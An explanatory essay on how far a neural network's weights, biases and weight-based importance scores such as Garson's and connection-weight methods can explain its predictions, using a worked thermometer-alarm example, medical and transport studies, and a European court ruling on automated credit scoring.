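# What the weights and biases of a neural network can and cannot explain to its users

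## What weights, biases and activation functions are, and the claim that they explain a prediction

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers. Small networks estimate a patient's risk from a few dozen entries in a health record. The language models behind chatbots are much larger networks, many with billions of adjustable numbers. In both cases the function consists of simple units in layers. A unit multiplies each signal that reaches it by a number, the weight of that connection, and adds up the products. It then adds one more number, its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed rule, the activation function. (Bias in this sense has nothing to do with unfairness. It is a constant that shifts the point at which the unit responds.)

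A designer chooses a network's architecture (which units connect to which) and its activation functions, and training sets the weights and biases. Together these specify the network completely, so it may seem that an operator could explain why the network refused a loan or flagged a patient by showing the weights and biases to whoever asked.

### A network with nine numbers

Take two readings, x1 and x2, say from two thermometers in the same room, and suppose that an alarm should go off when they disagree too much. A network with two hidden units, which are units between the inputs and the output, can do the job:

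h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2 − 1

The network raises a flag when y is above 0. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls it the most popular activation function. The network has six weights and three biases. The weights into h1 are 1 and −1, those into h2 are −1 and 1, and both hidden biases are 0. The output unit has two weights of 1 and a bias of −1.

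Working through the layers in order, from the inputs to the output, is the forward pass:

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |

Whichever reading is higher, one hidden unit outputs the size of the gap between the two readings and the other outputs zero. So y is the gap minus 1, and the network flags readings that differ by more than 1.

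If we keep all nine numbers but replace ReLU with the identity, which passes every sum on unchanged, then h1 + h2 = (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x1) = 0, so y is −1 for every input and the alarm never goes off. The same happens with tanh, another common activation function, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x) and the two hidden units cancel again. With a squaring rule the alarm works, but it goes off at a gap of about 0.71. Someone given only the weights and biases therefore could not tell whether the alarm works.

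The identity example generalizes. *Dive into Deep Learning* shows that two layers with no activation function between them are equivalent to one: W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2), where x is the list of inputs, each W is a table of weights and each b is a list of biases. In the thermometer network, W2W1 is a pair of zeros, so only the combined bias of −1 remains.

Published formulas sometimes leave out the activation function. *Immune-related gene signature to predict TACE refractoriness in patients with hepatocellular carcinoma* uses a network with hidden units to predict how liver-cancer patients respond to a treatment that blocks the tumour's blood supply. Yet the paper gives its score as a plain sum of each gene's expression multiplied by its "neural network weight", which includes neither hidden units nor an activation function. The sum may be useful as a score, but it differs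 from the calculation that a network with non-linear hidden units performs.

### How training sets the numbers, and what the inputs stand for

Developers set a real network's weights by training it rather than choosing them by hand. Training starts with mostly random weights and adjusts them using examples whose right answers the developers know. The usual method, gradient descent, computes for each weight and bias how the error would change if that number rose slightly, then moves the number a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

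One step of this can be done by hand. Suppose the thermometer network is finished except for its output bias, which is still 0. The training example is (2, 2), with a target of −1. The network outputs 0, so the squared error is 1, and its slope with respect to the bias is 2 × (0 − (−1)) = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the bias moves from 0 to −0.2, and repeated steps move it towards −1. The values at the end of training are the learned weights and biases. Training reduces error on examples, sometimes with a penalty on large weights, and nothing in it favours numbers that a person could interpret.

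A suicide-risk model has the same parts at a realistic size. In *Using Neural Networks with Routine Health Records to Identify Suicide Risk*, DelPozo-Banos, John and colleagues (2018) trained several small networks by gradient descent on the Welsh health records of 2,604 people who died by suicide and 20 matched controls for each. The networks had 62 inputs: age, sex, and 15 kinds of health event, such as a self-harm entry or a prescription of psychotropic drugs, each marked present or absent in each of four periods before death.

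The meaning of a 1 in the self-harm column depends on which diagnosis codes the researchers, with clinicians' help, sorted under that heading. Without the list of codes, nobody can say what the weights on that column apply to. The meaning of the weights also depends on the scale of the inputs. If the thermometer readings enter the network in tens of degrees, the same nine numbers describe an alarm that tolerates a gap of ten degrees. *A Comparison Between Tsetlin Machines and Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a study of recommendation systems, put all inputs on a common scale to make the first layer easier to read, but still found the many categorical inputs a hindrance. Anyone who discloses the weights therefore also has to disclose how the inputs are coded.

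### The claim and its five premises

DelPozo-Banos and colleagues come close to making this claim. They argue that the term "black box" has created a widespread misconception that neural networks are not transparent. In their view, a network may be too complex to reduce to a set of simple, meaningful rules, but it is still a mathematical equation. They write out the equation for the version of their network without hidden layers, which is logistic regression, but omit the equations for the other versions because they quickly become more complex. Their most accurate version had two hidden layers of ten units each, with 751 weights and biases in total.

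To find out how that network behaved, the researchers switched factors on and off in the records and observed how the estimated risk changed. A psychotropic prescription, for example, raised it by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. This method needs only black-box access, which means being able to submit inputs and see outputs. The researchers also had white-box access, since they had the weights, but they did not use it here. They conceded that their results did not unequivocally explain the model. Similarly, the review *Models to predict length of stay in the emergency department* included one neural network, which came with scores for the importance of each input because the network itself could not be represented in a comprehensible way.

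Other papers favour publishing the numbers. *Feed-Forward Neural Network Prediction of the Mechanical Properties of Sandcrete Materials* lists every final weight and bias so that any engineer can rebuild the model in a spreadsheet, and criticizes most papers on such networks for omitting them. *Predictive modelling of brain disorders with magnetic resonance imaging*, a systematic review, encourages researchers to share weights to improve transparency. *Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper* compares a model without its equation to a recipe without quantities, and says that clarity about the basis of a prediction lets staff and patients understand the evidence behind their care. Its example, though, is the Nottingham Prognostic Index for breast cancer, which is simple enough for anyone to see that a larger tumour raises the score: 0.2 times the tumour's diameter in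 centimetres, plus nodal stage, plus tumour grade.

Most of this advice helps another team reproduce the work by running the model and checking it. Showing that it also gives users an explanation takes a longer argument.

1. The weights, biases and activation functions, together with the architecture and the input coding, fix every output.
2. A calculation on these numbers can yield the reasons for a prediction.
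3. The numbers reflect the function that the network computes, and not accidents of how its training went.
4. Single weights, or small groups of them, have roles that a person can put into words.
5. The users can take in the result and do something with it.

The first premise is true, but little follows from it alone. (In a language model, the numbers determine the probability of each possible next word, and the word itself is often drawn at random according to those probabilities.) *Stop comparing spells*, an essay on reasoning in quantitative medicine, considers a network that puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 73%, and grants that such a model is interpretable only in the trivial sense that one can trace the computation. The doctor at the bedside wants to know whether the network has picked up an early sign of decline or a quirk of the hospital's data, and tracing the computation does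 not settle that.

The other four premises need testing, but the thermometer network is too easy a test. A reason for its flag at (3, 1) is simple to compute. The first reading exceeds the second by 2, and lowering the first reading to 2 would clear the flag. It is just as easy to describe the role of h1, which is to compute the amount by which the first reading exceeds the second.

Such descriptions are hard to find in larger networks. *Deep Learning* (2018), a critical appraisal of the field, points out that ordinary programmers give their variables readable names, whereas a network's developers can identify a parameter only by its position, such as unit i of layer j. The first layer can be an exception when its inputs are meaningful. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) cites AlexNet, an image classifier whose first-layer weights can be displayed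 as small colour patches because each weight acts on the red, green or blue of a pixel. In deeper layers, the channels no longer correspond to colours and the same display may mislead. Many networks also store more features than they have units, so features share weights, which researchers call superposition.

The premises can fail separately. Even if no single weight has a describable role, a calculation over all the weights might still produce a reason, though the user would then be reading the result of the calculation and not the weights. Accidents of training would do little harm to an explanation that is the same for every set of weights that implements the function. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can use what they receive, such as those in which researchers show participants a model's coefficients.

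### Three meanings of transparency, and the problem of scale

Disputes over whether neural networks are transparent often depend on what "transparent" means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind the prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand its training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will arrive at a unique solution. Linear models have this last property, but Lipton argued that deep networks do not.

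The thermometer network is simulatable and decomposable, but its final weights and biases provide no guarantee about how training would arrive at them.

Later papers have changed these definitions, in one case enough to change whether a neural network counts as transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines algorithmic transparency as the mathematical process from input to output being fully open to scrutiny. Any network meets that definition once its owner publishes the weights, so the definition restates the first premise. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a linear formula with four terms is easy to step through even if its inputs are elaborate constructions that mean nothing to the reader.

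Lipton also denied that linear models are inherently interpretable and neural networks inherently opaque. A linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact network. Its weights can also be easy to read but misleading, because they can change with the other inputs in the model. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

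"Reasonable time" is vague, but Lipton thought the limits of human cognition meant it could vary by only several orders of magnitude. Even with that latitude, a person could not work through a large network by hand. At one multiplication a second, the best suicide-risk network's 730 multiplications for one patient would take about 12 minutes. Many inputs are zero, which reduces the number of multiplications, but calculating the tanh values adds work. A million multiplications would take nearly 12 days without sleep. A billion would take about 32 years, and a language model with a billion weights uses roughly that many to process a single word or part of a word.

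Even after the 12 minutes, a person would have only the risk score that the computer had already supplied. Simulatability matters because a person who can run a small model in their head usually comes to see why it behaves as it does. As models grow, that benefit disappears long before the arithmetic becomes impossible.

### What an honest account requires

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge will act on it.

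Improved user performance also does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with it, because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly does not help either, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

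The full list of weights seems to avoid this problem because it is the computation itself rather than a description of it, but hardly anyone can use the full list. Any selection or summary of it is an approximation that will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every interpretation to have this flaw. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of rejecting it at the first counterexample. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it.

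One assumption they find behind existing tests is that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it interprets them differently. If so, two networks with identical behaviour but different weights would count against any explanation that simply recites the weights. The assumption is open to doubt, since two programs can sort the same list by different methods, but anyone who rejects it has to say what, beyond behaviour, an explanation should be faithful to.

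True statements can also mislead. "Each thermometer reading has one weight of 1 and one of −1 into the hidden layer" is correct, but a reader could easily and wrongly infer that the weights cancel and the readings make no difference. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue more generally in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that faithfulness is not enough, because an account must also match what people will take it to mean.

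*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) defines honest information as "true, as comprehensive as necessary, and without intent to deceive". This definition is too lenient for weights because it depends on intent. A company could publish a billion weights in good faith and leave its customers wrongly believing that they have an explanation. The paper itself lists information overload among the ways disclosure goes wrong, and notes that it can happen inadvertently. Under a stricter definition based on effect, an honest account is faithful to the computation, complete enough for its purpose, and not misleading to its reader.

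### Four kinds of user

How complete an explanation needs to be depends on who is asking. In *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) distinguished the concerns of expert and lay users, and found that explanation methods and interfaces for lay users were missing. Those asking can be divided more finely into people affected by a decision, professionals who rely on the output, auditors who check the model on behalf of others, and developers who build and repair it.

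European law has given a fairly direct answer for the person affected. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The scoring company then gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the result used against her. An expert for the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value it had given her on each factor.

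The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The woman in the case was entitled to learn the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. In the terms used above, the Court required an account that is both faithful and usable. The judgment concerns credit scoring in general, not neural networks specifically, but it plainly rules out providing only the weights.

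Professionals need explanations that help them decide what to do next. According to *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network*, a study of deaths in hospital after surgery, clinicians want to know which variables raised a patient's risk so that they can adjust the treatment. However, a variable can raise the score without being a cause that treatment could change. Few professionals ask for the network's parameters. *Neural network model outperforms conventional equations in LDL cholesterol estimation* describes a network with only three inputs, all routine blood measurements, yet considers full architectural transparency unnecessary for everyday clinical use. It recommends showing the main drivers of the estimate instead.

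An auditor has more time and better tools, and a different task, which includes checking whether a company's explanation to its customers is true of the model it runs. The full set of numbers is useful for this even if nobody can read it, because the auditor can run the model and compare its behavior with the explanation. The Court's ruling allows for such checks, because a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

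Developers already have the weights. According to Mei and colleagues, developers' aims include debugging a system and predicting how it will behave in the world. A partial or highly technical account can be useful for these purposes if the developer knows where it stops being reliable.

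## Input importance calculated from the weights

Linear regression is the easiest case for the second premise, that a calculation on a model's numbers can yield the reasons for its predictions. The model is y = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + …, which is a network without hidden units. Its weights are the coefficients β1, β2 and so on, and its bias is β0. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) uses this formula to distinguish global from local explanations. A coefficient is a global explanation because it gives an input's effect on predictions in general. Multiplying the coefficient by one patient's value for that input gives a local explanation, which is the input's contribution to a single prediction.

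Suppose a hospital predicts the length of a stay in days as

stay = 2 + 0.05 × age + 1 × diabetes

with age in years and diabetes as 1 or 0. Every extra year adds 0.05 days, whoever the patient is. For a 60-year-old with diabetes the model predicts 6 days, of which 3 come from age and 1 from diabetes.

Logistic regression predicts a probability, and its weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds. With a coefficient of 0.7, a one-unit increase in the input multiplies the odds by about 2. This raises a patient's risk from 10% to about 18%, or from 50% to about 67%. The same coefficient can therefore change the risk by different amounts, depending on the patient's other inputs.

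### Where regression coefficients already mislead

In the hospital's formula, the coefficient for diabetes is 20 times the coefficient for age, but only because age is measured in years. If age were measured in decades, its coefficient would be 0.5 and every prediction would stay the same. Age changes the prediction by 2.5 days between a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old, which is more than diabetes can change it.

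Statisticians often rank inputs by the absolute value of the t-statistic, as *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) notes. The t-statistic is an input's coefficient divided by its standard error, so changing the input's units does not affect it. But it measures the strength of the evidence that an effect exists rather than the size of the effect, so even a trivial effect gets a large t-statistic with enough data.

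Correlated inputs cause another problem, because very different weights can give the same predictions. Suppose a model predicts a building's demand for cooling from two thermometer readings, x1 and x2, that always agreed during training. Then 2x1, x1 + x2 and 5x1 − 3x2 give identical predictions on all the training data. Someone who read the coefficients 5 and −3 would conclude that a higher second reading lowers demand. Real thermometers disagree slightly, so small measurement errors may determine which coefficients the model learns.

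Omitting a variable that is related to an input can reverse the sign of that input's weight. In an invented population based on Lipton's example of flu and vaccination, 800 of 1,000 old people and 100 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated. Among the old, 20% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, 2% of the vaccinated and 12% of the unvaccinated do. The vaccinated therefore have a risk 10 percentage points lower in both groups, and a regression that includes age group gives the same difference. A regression on vaccination alone gives the vaccinated a risk 2.7 points higher (18% against 15.3%), because most of them are old.

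Each of these coefficients correctly describes how its own formula uses an input. The errors come from reading a coefficient as a measure of importance, or as a prediction of what would happen if somebody got vaccinated. Scores for networks with hidden units have all of these problems and some additional ones.

### Two ways to add up the paths

In a network with hidden units, an input has no single weight because it reaches the output by several paths, one through each hidden unit. The simplest score adds up the absolute values of the weights leaving the input, but *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) points out that these weights can be large but have little effect if later weights are small. Better-known scores use the weights along the whole path. Below, w(i,h) is the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and v(h) is the weight from that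 hidden unit to the output.

Garson's method, from 1991, divides the influence among the inputs as percentages:

1. For each hidden unit, take the absolute values of the incoming weights and divide each by their total, so that the inputs' shares in that unit add up to 1.
2. Multiply each share by the absolute value of the unit's output weight.
3. For each input, add up the results over all hidden units, then rescale so that the inputs add up to 100%.

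Before the rescaling, the formula is

G(i) = Σₕ |v(h)| × |w(i,h)| / Σₖ |w(k,h)|

where k runs over all the inputs. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of biomass processing, prints this version. Other papers put the output weight inside the fraction, both above and below the line, where it cancels. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), which forecasts radon levels in an underground laboratory, gives such a formula, and *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* carries out the cancellation explicitly. The result depends on the input weights alone.

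Whether the output weights cancel in the formula can change which input ranks first. Suppose inputs A and B feed one hidden unit with weights 9 and 1 and another with weights 3 and 7, and the two units' output weights are 0.1 and 10. A gets 60% of the importance if the output weights cancel, but B gets 69% if they don't. A reader who sees only "importance by Garson's method" therefore needs to know which formula the software used.

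The connection-weight method, which de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, credit to Olden and Jackson (2002), is simpler and keeps the signs:

O(i) = Σₕ w(i,h) × v(h)

This is the product W2W1 from the previous section, so the scores are the coefficients the network would have without its activation functions.

A blog post, *Day32* (2017), applies the connection-weight method to published weights for a network with three inputs and four hidden units. The first input's weight into the first hidden unit is −0.8604 and that unit's output weight is −5.2075, so this path contributes their product, 4.48. The other three paths contribute 2.15, 0.62 and 1.69, so the input's total score is 8.94. Garson's method gives the percentages below for the same weights.

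| Input | Garson, output weights cancelled | Garson, output weights kept | Connection weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 18% | 12% | 8.9 |
| x2 | 57% | 65% | 63.3 |
| x3 | 25% | 23% | 19.5 |

The inputs are in the same order in all three columns. This is partly luck, because the two weights on every path in this network have the same sign, so the paths' contributions don't cancel.

### Both scores on the thermometer network

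The first reading's weights into the two hidden units are 1 and −1, and both output weights are 1, so its connection-weight score is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The second reading also scores 0. The network's output depends only on these two readings, yet each gets the same score as an input with no connection to the network.

Garson's method gives each reading 50% of the importance, which is reasonable. But the percentages don't show whether a higher reading triggers the alarm or clears it, and a higher first reading can do either. The method would also give 50% each if all four input weights were 1, even though the network would then respond to the sum of the readings and the alarm would detect warmth instead of disagreement.

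Neither formula contains a bias. If the output bias went from −1 to −10, the alarm would tolerate a gap of ten degrees, but all the scores would stay the same. Koenen and Wright say that the connection-weight method ignores all biases and activation functions. Garson's method ignores them too. Multiplying the connection-weight scores by the input values gives a local version with the same problem. At readings of 3 and 1, the alarm goes off, but both contributions are zero (0 × 3 and 0 × 1).

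According to *Variable importance using connection weights*, in the documentation of the R package NeuralNetTools, the connection-weight score has the advantage that paths of opposite sign offset one another, whereas Garson's absolute values may mislead. This is sometimes right. Suppose we add a humidity sensor to the thermometer network and connect it with a weight of 1 to each of two new hidden units, which have output weights of 1 and −1. The two new units always output the same number, so their contributions cancel and humidity never affects the alarm. Its connection-weight score is correctly 0, while Garson's method gives humidity 50% and each thermometer 25%. However, the thermometers also have connection-weight scores of 0, even though they alone determine the alarm, so the score cannot distinguish them from humidity.

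### When a score describes the network correctly

The reason for these errors is visible in the exact formula for how much the output changes when one input rises slightly:

slope for input i = Σₕ w(i,h) × f′(h) × v(h)

Here f′(h) is the slope of the activation function at the hidden unit's current sum. For ReLU, it is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. The connection-weight score is this formula with every f′(h) set to 1. In the thermometer network, only one hidden unit is active whenever the readings differ, so only one of the two paths contributes and the paths don't cancel. The biases affect the result because they help determine which units are active.

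The score is therefore exact if all the hidden units are active for all realistic inputs, or if there is no activation function. Its sign is right under a weaker condition, which is that all the paths from an input have the same sign and the activation function never decreases, as is true of ReLU and tanh. Raising the input can then push the output only one way. Anyone with the weights can check whether the paths have the same sign by listing the path products separately. If they do, the size of the score for ReLU and tanh is also an upper limit on the slope, though the actual slope may be much smaller, or zero, for most patients.

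Even if a network's output only rises or only falls as each input increases, the inputs can interact in ways that the scores miss. For example, a network might predict the danger to a patient from two yes/no inputs, which mark whether the patient takes each of two drugs. With one hidden unit, y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the output is 1 if the patient takes both drugs and 0 otherwise. If the bias is 0 instead of −1, each drug adds 1 to the output by itself. Both networks have connection-weight scores of 1 and 1 and Garson scores of 50% and 50%, so a doctor can't tell from the scores whether stopping one of the two drugs would remove the predicted danger or only halve it.

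A single signed number per input can mislead even when the inputs act separately. If risk rises with both fever and abnormally low body temperature, one hidden unit may respond to high temperature and another to low, and their paths may cancel in the sum. The number is a faithful summary when each input pushes the output in one direction, and by about the same amount whatever the other inputs are. In roughly those cases, linear regression would also have been adequate.

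More hidden layers make the condition harder to meet. Each input of the suicide-risk network described earlier reaches the output by 100 paths (ten units in one layer times ten in the next), and a path counts only if the units on it respond. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* considers weight-based scores unlikely to work well in deeper networks because an inactive unit's outgoing weights don't indicate its importance. The connection-weight formula extends easily to any number of layers, but it is still the formula for a network without activation functions.

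### Tests on simulated data and on retrained networks

These objections do not show how often the scores fail in practice. In an early comparison of methods, Gevrey and colleagues (2003) used real ecological data, for which nobody knew the true importance of the inputs. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, instead generated data from numerical relationships they had defined, trained networks on them, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. The average similarity between the two rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's method, the most commonly used in ecology, came last. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly.

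This is good evidence that the method can recover a ranking from data like theirs. Olden and colleagues say that the comparison generalizes to other data, which seems too strong. A true ranking exists only if each input has a single, fixed importance, and that assumption excludes cases such as the two drugs. The test also measures how well the ranking matches the relationships in the data, which shows how well it describes the network only if the network has learned those relationships correctly. Users who ask for an explanation often want to find out whether the network has learned them correctly.

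Later work weakened the method's lead. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, proposed randomizing one input at a time to measure how much each contributes to the output. De Oña and Garrido report that this did as well as connection weights on complex ecological systems. Using the weights therefore gave no advantage in accuracy over a method that needs only black-box access. *Variance-Based Feature Importance in Neural Networks* proposes a score that combines the final weights with how much each input's weights fluctuated during training. These scores correlate strongly with importance scores from random forests, a different type of model. This suggests that both models picked up the same patterns in the data, which is again a weaker claim than saying the scores are faithful to the network.

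De Oña and Garrido tested whether importance scores stay similar when a network is retrained. They used 858 surveys of bus passengers in Granada to train networks that predicted overall satisfaction from ratings of twelve aspects of the service, such as frequency, speed and cleanliness. They trained 50 networks for each of 30 hidden-layer sizes and chose the size with the lowest average error, six hidden units. The 50 networks of this size differed only in their random initial weights. The researchers calculated the importance of the inputs in each one by connection weights, by average slopes, and by two methods that vary the inputs and observe the output.

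When importance was calculated from connection weights or slopes, any of the twelve inputs could score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the network. Most of the networks predicted well, with average errors below 5%. A bus company that trained only one network could therefore have reported almost any aspect of its service as decisive.

The two methods that vary the inputs gave narrower ranges for some inputs, and one of them always put frequency above 70%. But the researchers called the rankings from these methods too unpredictable as well. Because these methods depend only on a network's outputs, their variation means that the 50 networks did not all compute the same function. Part of the spread in the connection-weight scores may therefore reflect real differences in what the networks compute. Another part may come from networks that compute much the same function with different weights,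 which a later section examines.

As a remedy, de Oña and Garrido propose averaging each score over the 50 networks. After averaging, all four methods ranked frequency, speed and information highest, in that order, but the percentages still depended on the method. Cleanliness scored 3% and 7% with the two methods that vary the inputs, 27% with connection weights and 44% with slopes. Averaging makes sense for a researcher who wants to know what matters to bus passengers, but it is of little use to someone who received a prediction from one network, because the average may be wrong about that network.

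### A network with one weight for each input

Another approach is to give each input its own weight. *ExpDNN* (Chen, 2020) adds an "explainable layer" before the other layers. Each input connects to a single unit in this layer, with no bias or non-linear activation function, and these weights all start at 1. The later layers can still model interactions. After training, Chen takes the absolute value of each weight in the explainable layer as the importance of its input, provided that the network's error is low.

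On the Iris dataset, which classifies flowers by four measurements, the weights were 1.89 for petal width, 1.84 for petal length and about 0.88 for each sepal measurement. Two smaller tests show why these weights are not safe to rely on, even though the Iris results look sensible. In the first, the network learned "exclusive or", where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Chen added two inputs that never changed, one always 0 and one always 1. The two real inputs got weights of 1.98. The constant 1 got 1.72, although it carries no information, and the constant 0 got exactly 1.

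Both numbers result from gradient descent. When an input is always 0, the gradient for its weight is also 0, so the weight keeps its initial value. An input that is always 1 acts as an extra bias, and training may make its weight arbitrarily large. Chen correctly points out that the real inputs still rank first, but someone who did not already know which inputs were real would have no threshold for separating 1.98 from 1.72.

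In the other test, the output was one input plus 0.2. When the network also received three constant inputs, the weights were 1.35 for the real input and about 0.05 for each constant. Chen then replaced one constant with a mirror image of the real input, which fell as the real input rose. The weights of the two remaining constants grew to about 0.61 in absolute value, and the mirror image (1.39) ranked above the original (1.00), although either would have been enough to predict the output. Correlated inputs cause the same problem in linear regression, and the extra layer does not solve it. The later layers can also offset any change in the explainable layer. For example, if an input's weight is halved and the weights after it are doubled, the network computes the same function.

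### Scores as a screening tool

Applied researchers still use both scores. In 2025, *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* used Garson's method on a network that estimates the concentrations of two similar pollutants from two electric currents. It found that each pollutant's own current matters most for its own estimate. The paper also tabulates the weights, which show the signs that Garson's percentages leave out. For the first pollutant, in each of the first three hidden units listed, the path from its own current is positive and the path from the other current is negative. The network seems to be subtracting the interfering signal, which is more useful for a chemist to know than a percentage.

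Medical studies use these scores too. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* extends Garson's method to a network with two hidden layers. It acknowledges that the result, unlike the hazard ratios of a conventional survival model, does not show whether a factor raises or lowers the risk. *Predicting age at onset of type 1 diabetes in children* uses connection weights, finds a score near zero for family history of the disease, and concludes that family history has no substantial importance. This does not follow, because a score near zero can come from small weights or from large ones that cancel, as the thermometer network shows. Garson's method, or a list of the separate path products, would have helped to distinguish the two cases.

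Defenders of these scores can answer that nobody should expect a full explanation from them. The documentation in NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* calls a network's weights only "partially analogous" to regression coefficients, and its companion page warns against comparing connection-weight scores between different models. A score can still be useful if it narrows down which inputs to study by better methods. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses connection weights in roughly this way on gene-activity data. It notes that no importance method is a gold standard, and reports that genes whose links to blood pressure had been replicated in earlier research scored relatively high.

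Researchers can also test whether a path through the network is stronger than expected by chance. *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks* describes a procedure that randomizes the outcomes, trains a network on the randomized data and records the product of the weights along every path. Researchers can then remove paths from the real network that are no stronger than those in the randomized one, which makes the real network easier to interpret. Because the procedure tests each path separately, paths with opposite signs do not cancel each other out.

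The reply is fair, but it changes which errors matter most. Discarding a decisive input may hide it for good, which is worse than the extra work of keeping a useless one. In this respect, Garson's method is the safer screen, although it came last in the simulations. On the thermometer network, connection weights would discard both readings, while Garson's method would keep them, along with the irrelevant humidity sensor. A Garson score of exactly zero even proves that an input has no effect on the output, because every path from that input must then contain a zero weight. But trained networks seldom contain exact zeros, and a small nonzero score does not prove that an input is unimportant.

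Anyone who has suitable data and can run the model can instead screen its inputs by randomizing them, without the weights. Weight-based scores are more useful when there are no data, because the connection-weight method does not depend on any, as Koenen and Wright note. An auditor who has a hospital's network but is not allowed to see its patients' records could calculate the scores, then use the path products to decide which invented patients to run through the network.

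## The exact formula behind one prediction, and the questions it leaves open

The connection-weight score treats every hidden unit as active. For a single prediction, this error can be avoided, because the forward pass shows which units are active. The network then reduces to a linear formula that gives its output exactly.

A ReLU unit either passes its weighted sum on, which amounts to multiplying it by 1, or outputs zero, which amounts to multiplying it by 0. Let S be a table with these ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A network with one hidden layer then becomes

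y = W2S(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2SW1)x + (W2Sb1 + b2)

This is the formula for two merged layers from the first section, except that S removes the inactive units. W2SW1 contains one coefficient for each input, and the second bracket is a constant that combines the biases.

The same step works at any depth. If one layer's sums are a linear formula of the inputs, Ax + a, then the next layer's sums are WS(Ax + a) + b = (WSA)x + (WSa + b), which is also linear. Since the first layer's sums are linear, so are all the others. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) derives this for every activation function made of straight pieces. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the algebra by treating each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

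In the thermometer network, readings of 3 and 1 activate only h1, so the formula is y = x1 − x2 − 1. Readings of 1 and 3 activate only h2, so the formula is y = x2 − x1 − 1. Both give y = 1, but the signs of x1 and x2 are swapped, so raising x1 strengthens the alarm in the first case and weakens it in the second.

At (2, 2), both sums are exactly zero and raising either reading raises the output, so no single linear formula fits on all sides of that point. Such points are rare, but tanh is a more serious exception because it has no straight pieces. The suicide-risk network uses tanh, so a linear formula for one of its patients only approximates the effect of small changes. If a network ends by converting a sum into a probability, the formula gives the sum before that conversion, and its coefficients work like those of logistic regression.

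### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

*A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) uses almost the same calculation to work out how much each input contributes to a prediction, and concludes that the network is then "no longer a black box". The method divides each unit's output by its weighted sum. For ReLU, this ratio is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The method then multiplies each input value by the weights and ratios along each path to the output, and adds up the results.

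One of Oh's examples has inputs of 6, 6 and 10 and two hidden units. The first unit's sum is 0.1 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 3.4. The second unit's sum is −1.2, so it outputs zero. Multiplying each term in the first unit's sum by the unit's output weight of 0.4 gives the three inputs' contributions, 0.24, −0.48 and 1.6, which add up to the network's output of 1.36. In a ReLU network, each input's contribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient in the exact formula.

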